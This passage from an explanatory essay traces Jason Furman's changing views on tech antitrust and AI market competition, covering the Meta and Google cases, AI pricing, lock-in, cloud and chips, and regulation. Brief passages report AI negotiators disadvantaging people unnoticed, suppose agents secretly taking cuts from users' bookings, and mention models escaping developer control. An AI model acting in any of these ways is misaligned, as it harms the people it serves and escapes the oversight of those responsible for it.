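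Furman was right that the case against Meta might fail, but the reasons pose a problem for his wider argument. In 2019 he said that newcomers had replaced leading platforms mainly in the early days of the web. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and became Meta's fiercest competitor. It chose videos by users' interests, so new users could enjoy it before any of their friends had joined. This made Facebook's network effects much less of an obstacle to TikTok's growth.

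The commission had also argued, as Furman did in 2019, that a free platform can harm users by lowering its quality. One of the commission's examples was the growing number of ads on Facebook and Instagram. Boasberg accepted that Meta showed more ads, but found that they had become more relevant and that the apps had improved. His finding shows how hard the general theory is to prove in court, though it does not refute it.

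The ruling is less convincing as an answer to a story Furman told in the 2020 debate. A friend of his had quit Facebook in protest and told everyone to find him on Instagram, even though the same company owned it, because he had nowhere else to go. TikTok can compete for that friend's spare time without giving him a way to reach the people he knows. Boasberg found that much of this contact now happens through private messages and group chats. Those are alternatives to Facebook, but Meta also owns WhatsApp, one of the largest messaging apps, which both sides had agreed to leave out of the market definition.

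The case also did not settle whether the authorities should have blocked the two purchases. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the court never assessed their effects on competition. The commission could have sued under merger law, which does not require proof of a monopoly, but it chose a monopolisation case.

### The appeals and the cases still to come

Both cases are now on appeal. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reported in July that the government wanted the court to reverse the decision letting Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others. Google wants the monopoly finding overturned and argues that it competed fairly, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides jointly asked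 for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported that in October the Federal Trade Commission pressed the appeals court to revive its case against Meta. Reviving it may be difficult because the lower court's decision depends heavily on findings of fact, which appeal judges rarely overturn.

In a separate case over advertising technology, a federal judge in Virginia ordered Google to open up its system for placing advertisements but refused to break up the business. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counted this as the government's third failure in three attempts to break up a large technology company. Trials of Amazon and Apple are still to come.

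Furman joined a Harvard panel on 3 February 2026 to discuss whether the Google and Meta cases had produced tangible benefits. The written summary of Kimmelman, Rose and Wheeler (2026), *Has Antitrust Enforcement Tamed the Tech Giants?*, lists the panel's questions but not Furman's answers.

Furman's 2020 warning about delay has held up well. The Google case took more than five years to reach a final judgment, and the appeal is unresolved. Britain's regulatory route was no faster, as it designated Google a month after Mehta's remedies opinion. But much of that delay came from creating the regulator's legal powers, which Britain will not have to do again for the next company.

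## AI models and chips: why Furman changed his mind about concentration

In 2019 and 2020 Furman expected the next important technology to be AI, and he thought it would help the big platforms rather than unseat them. He told Congress in 2019 that the existing large companies might well be best able to use AI, because it depended on data and they had so much of it. He was firmer a year later in the Technology Policy Institute debate, calling the dominant companies "poised to be most successful".

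He withdrew the prediction on 25 February 2026 in a New York Times essay, *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn’t have been more wrong*. He wrote that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were competing so hard that they had to pass the gains from innovation on to users.

### Why he changed his mind

Furman observed that the lead in AI kept changing and new companies kept entering the market. Users could easily switch chatbots or use several at once. Staff moved between the companies, which he contrasted with the era when Silicon Valley employers agreed not to poach each other's workers. Customers could also choose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. There was competition in chips as well.

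Other researchers had noticed the same change earlier. In September 2023 the economist Anton Korinek and the technology researcher Jai Vipra wrote that OpenAI had most of the market and that its GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. A year later they had to rewrite the paper. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4. When users compared answers, OpenAI's top-ranked model was expected to beat Anthropic's fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

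More companies have since entered the market for language models. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, counted 47 developers in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight developers offered the best performance available at some price, up from only two developers three years earlier. A developer typically held that position for only a few months.

The race was still close at the end of 2026. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated that in early December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models.

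These rankings measure quality, but customers do not always choose on that basis. Korinek and Vipra noted that OpenAI was far ahead in users and revenue in late 2024, though competitors' models were nearly as good. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cited research finding that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, although open ones were often cheaper and increasingly comparable. Several closed-model companies share that revenue, so the figure does not show a monopoly, but it does suggest that open-weight models have put less pressure on the leaders than a three-month lag implies.

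### How fast prices have fallen

Furman's essay quotes an analysis that put the price of "GPT-4-equivalent performance" at $0.40 per million tokens, down from $20 in late 2022. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) The price fell 98% over about 3.2 years, or roughly 70% a year, as Furman wrote (0.02^(1/3.2) ≈ 0.29, so each year's price was about 29% of the previous year's).

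The $20 starting price, however, is for GPT-3.5, a weaker model. Epoch AI lists it as GPT-3.5's price in November 2022, and Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) uses the same figure for GPT-3.5's level of performance. Customers could not buy GPT-4's performance in late 2022, because OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The mistake seems to come from Introl's *Inference Unit Economics* (2025), a company blog post with almost the same wording as Furman's quotation. GPT-4 cost $37.50 at release, according to Epoch AI. The price fell by about 80% a year from there, so the mistake made Furman's case look slightly weaker than it was.

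How fast prices are falling also depends heavily on the measure. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the score and the benchmark. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or only about 50% a year. A lower price per token does not always mean a lower bill, because AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, use far more tokens than chatbots do.

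The timing of the improvements is better evidence of competition than falling prices, since even a monopolist would normally cut its price if its costs collapsed. Korinek and Vipra noted that OpenAI repeatedly updated its models shortly after a competitor took first place in a popular ranking. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their prices within six weeks. Furman also pointed to subscriptions, which still cost $20 a month after three years of large improvements.

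### Does AI have the features that make markets tip?

In *Who'll win AI race?*, a September interview with Sweet (2026) for the Harvard Gazette, Furman compared AI with the older platforms on network effects and switching. He said that he needed to be on Facebook if other people were, but he can use Claude while they use ChatGPT. A new chatbot can be useful to its first customer, which is probably the biggest difference between AI and social media.

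He also said that switching from Claude to ChatGPT was relatively easy "so far". By his own 2019 standards, this is only partly reassuring. Changing the search engine on an iPhone was also easy, but he took Google's payments to Apple as evidence that few people did it. OpenAI's lead in users over similar products in 2024 could reflect the same kind of habit. It could also reflect the company's brand, another feature on his list.

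The comparisons for the rest of the 2019 list are not Furman's own, and they give his new view less support.

Data have so far protected the incumbents less than Furman expected. Newcomers could train language models largely on text from the public internet, so they did not need a search engine's records of its users. Google had those records, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but Korinek and Vipra wrote that the rapid rise of these models still caught the company by surprise. Google has since caught up. Data could matter more in future if companies improve their models by learning from their own users, a feedback loop that the OECD lists among the risks to competition.

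Training a model creates strong economies of scale because a lab pays for it once, however many customers it has. These economies are weaker when people use the model, since each answer needs a noticeable amount of computing, while showing an ordinary web page to another visitor costs almost nothing. Economies of scope are also strong, because the same model can write code, summarise documents and deal with customers. Korinek and Vipra concluded that these economies might concentrate the market later, despite the fierce competition they saw in 2024.

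The biggest change in the comparison is capital. In 2019 Furman's panel worried that start-ups could not borrow against software. AI start-ups have raised enormous sums, including $6.6 billion for OpenAI in a single round in October 2024, but they need far more than a new search engine or social network did. The OECD put capital spending by the five largest American technology companies at $400 billion in 2025 and the forecast for 2026 at $660 billion. By October, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reported plans by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone that add up to as much as $740 billion for that year.

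Together, these features make a market with a few large AI companies more likely than one with a single winner. Such a market would be more competitive than search, but less open than the figure of 47 developers might suggest.

### Who needs the best model?

The number of companies that can survive depends partly on how many customers insist on the best model. Furman told Sweet that AI might be like a car that gets faster every year. A racing driver cares whether it can do 400 or 500 miles an hour, but for most people anything above 100 is irrelevant. He expected the best models to matter for cybersecurity, espionage and some advanced research, while everyone else could increasingly manage with much weaker models. A company could then survive without matching the leaders' spending.

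The day before the interview appeared, Furman moderated a Harvard forum with Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist (The Harvard Crimson, *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI*, 2026). Zhao Ying (2026) wrote for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that McCrory described a finding that complicates the car analogy. When AI models negotiated with each other, the stronger ones systematically got better terms, and people did not notice they were at a disadvantage.

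If AI agents bargain over rents, salaries and supply contracts, a model that was good enough last year may lose its owner money once the other side has a better one. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells top models, and bargaining is only one use of AI. But the result gives a reason why ordinary customers might keep paying for the best models.

### Where companies could still gain control

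Furman concedes that entry is expensive. Korinek and Vipra thought xAI's rise showed how contestable the market was "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". Few people are willing to spend that much, and the amounts have grown since. Most of the newcomers the OECD counted are presumably competing in cheaper parts of the market.

Another objection is that today's low prices cannot last. Korinek and Vipra reported that prices barely covered variable costs, the costs of serving each customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which companies with near-identical products undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of one more sale. Customers benefit, but nothing is left to pay for training. Some labs may therefore have to merge or close, and the survivors could then charge more. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that large technology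 companies can bear such losses the longest.

Furman acknowledged in February that profits were uncertain. In September he added that the labs' valuations and spending were what one would expect from companies trying to dominate everything, but that it was "far from certain" they could. That doubt makes him less worried about monopoly, but it also implies that investors may be paying too much. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant companies absorb their competitors unless regulators act first.

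The two views are compatible, since fierce competition could produce the losses that lead to consolidation. Stricter merger control of the kind Furman proposed in 2019 would help, though less than usual, because American merger law makes some allowance for buying a company that would otherwise fail. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models might remain useful to other companies after a crash, much as old railway lines did. These models could limit how much the surviving companies raised prices, at least until the models became outdated.

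#### Memory and lock-in

Switching chatbots may also become harder. A chatbot with years of information about a user's work, preferences and health worries is more useful than one without it, and a user who switches has to start again. Furman's 2019 proposal for data mobility would address this directly if people could take their history to a competitor in a usable form. Past conversations are probably easier to transfer than whatever a company has inferred from them.

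Businesses already face a version of this. Wheeler wrote for Brookings that companies build their applications around the features of one model, and that hundreds of applications faced costly changes when OpenAI altered how they connected to GPT-3.5.

#### Cloud computing and chips

AI labs depend on a small number of companies for computing and sometimes for money. By November 2024, Microsoft had provided OpenAI with close to $14 billion in funding. According to Wheeler, three companies control about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. The AI Now Institute says the cloud companies gain from this dependence because every AI developer needs more and more computing.

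Furman's old prediction holds up better for cloud computing than for models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were all on his 2019 list of dominant companies, and they can profit from AI even when another company has the best chatbot. Their advantage comes from capital and data centres, however, whereas he had expected it to come from data. This is also a more familiar kind of bottleneck, and the European Commission's argument for treating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers relies partly on the cost of leaving them.

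Chips are even more concentrated. The OECD cites an estimate that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips most AI developers use. This figure is old and leaves out the specialised AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Those chips support Furman's point that there is competition in chips. But they mostly come from the companies that dominate cloud computing, so a lab that uses them to rely less on Nvidia becomes more dependent on its cloud provider.

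#### Distribution and personal agents

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, is most concerned about AI agents that shop, search and make bookings for people. Its *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* summarises a June 2026 report by Sally Hubbard, who argues that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are building agents into products people already use. An agent could book an expensive flight and take a cut, and its user might never find out. A dominant company could also use its control of distribution to shut out better agents. In January the institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) reported that Amazon was seeking to police the market for AI agents, and warned that agents might get worse once a few companies dominated.

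A better chatbot doesn't help a competitor much if customers never see it. Even the International Center for Law & Economics, which is generally sceptical of new regulation and describes intense rivalry among AI assistants, writes that this rivalry increasingly depends on how companies get the assistants to users. The ban on exclusive contracts for Gemini in the Google search case addresses part of the problem, but it would not stop Google from offering Gemini to people who already use Gmail or Android.

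Model companies can have a similar conflict of interest when they compete with businesses that build on their models. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which competes with other companies' tools that may rely on Anthropic's models. The article calls for neutrality rules. Furman's 2019 reasoning suggests waiting to impose such rules until a model company becomes a bottleneck, because a software maker that can easily switch to another model already has some protection.

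### What he would regulate

Furman's change of mind about concentration did not make him an opponent of regulation. Furman (2025), in *Regulating AI*, a book chapter that grew out of a Wall Street Journal article, set out six principles:

- weigh the benefits of AI against its risks, including the harm from delaying it;
- compare AI with humans and not with perfection;
- remove existing rules that hold it back, such as obstacles to building data centres;
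- leave new rules to the regulators that already oversee each industry;
- avoid rules that protect incumbents;
- use other policies for problems that AI regulation cannot solve.

The principle about existing regulators rests on comparing AI to electricity and linear regression, a basic statistical method. No single agency oversees every product that uses either one. Different agencies oversee medical devices, cars and stock trading, and they know what can go wrong in each. Furman wanted them to judge what an AI product does in their field rather than its methods. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, has developed a way to approve medical devices whose algorithms change after approval, which its usual rules might not have allowed.

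Furman worries that a central agency might protect incumbents by requiring a licence to develop AI. Large companies can afford the lawyers and paperwork, but a newcomer may not be able to. He compared such rules to medieval guild rules and to American laws that make hospitals prove a need before they expand. He added that technology giants' enthusiasm for regulation "should raise red flags".

Furman proposed a regulator for digital markets but opposes one for AI, and the two agencies would do different jobs. The digital regulator would deal only with market power, and its code of conduct would exempt small companies. An AI super-regulator would cover AI wherever people used it, and a licensing system could burden a start-up as much as Google. The digital regulator could also act against an AI company that became a bottleneck, without a new agency. But Furman's fear that big companies would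 capture an AI super-regulator applies to the digital one too, as his earlier debate with Wright showed.

He preferred to address AI's effects on wages and jobs with training, wage subsidies and more redistribution through taxes and benefits. He made a similar argument in an August 2026 debate about capitalism. Harvard Magazine's *Jason Furman* (2026) quoted him as saying that no amount of cajoling would change corporations much, and that "what will change corporations is competition". He also wanted regulation, progressive taxes and a strong safety net.

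This division of labour doesn't suit some dangers. In September Furman described AI systems going rogue as a problem that the United States and China share. The Food and Drug Administration can examine an AI medical device and the Federal Aviation Administration can examine an autopilot, but neither is an obvious choice to examine a general-purpose model that could escape its developer's control. Competition would not solve this problem either, and it might make a company less willing to delay a release for more tests.
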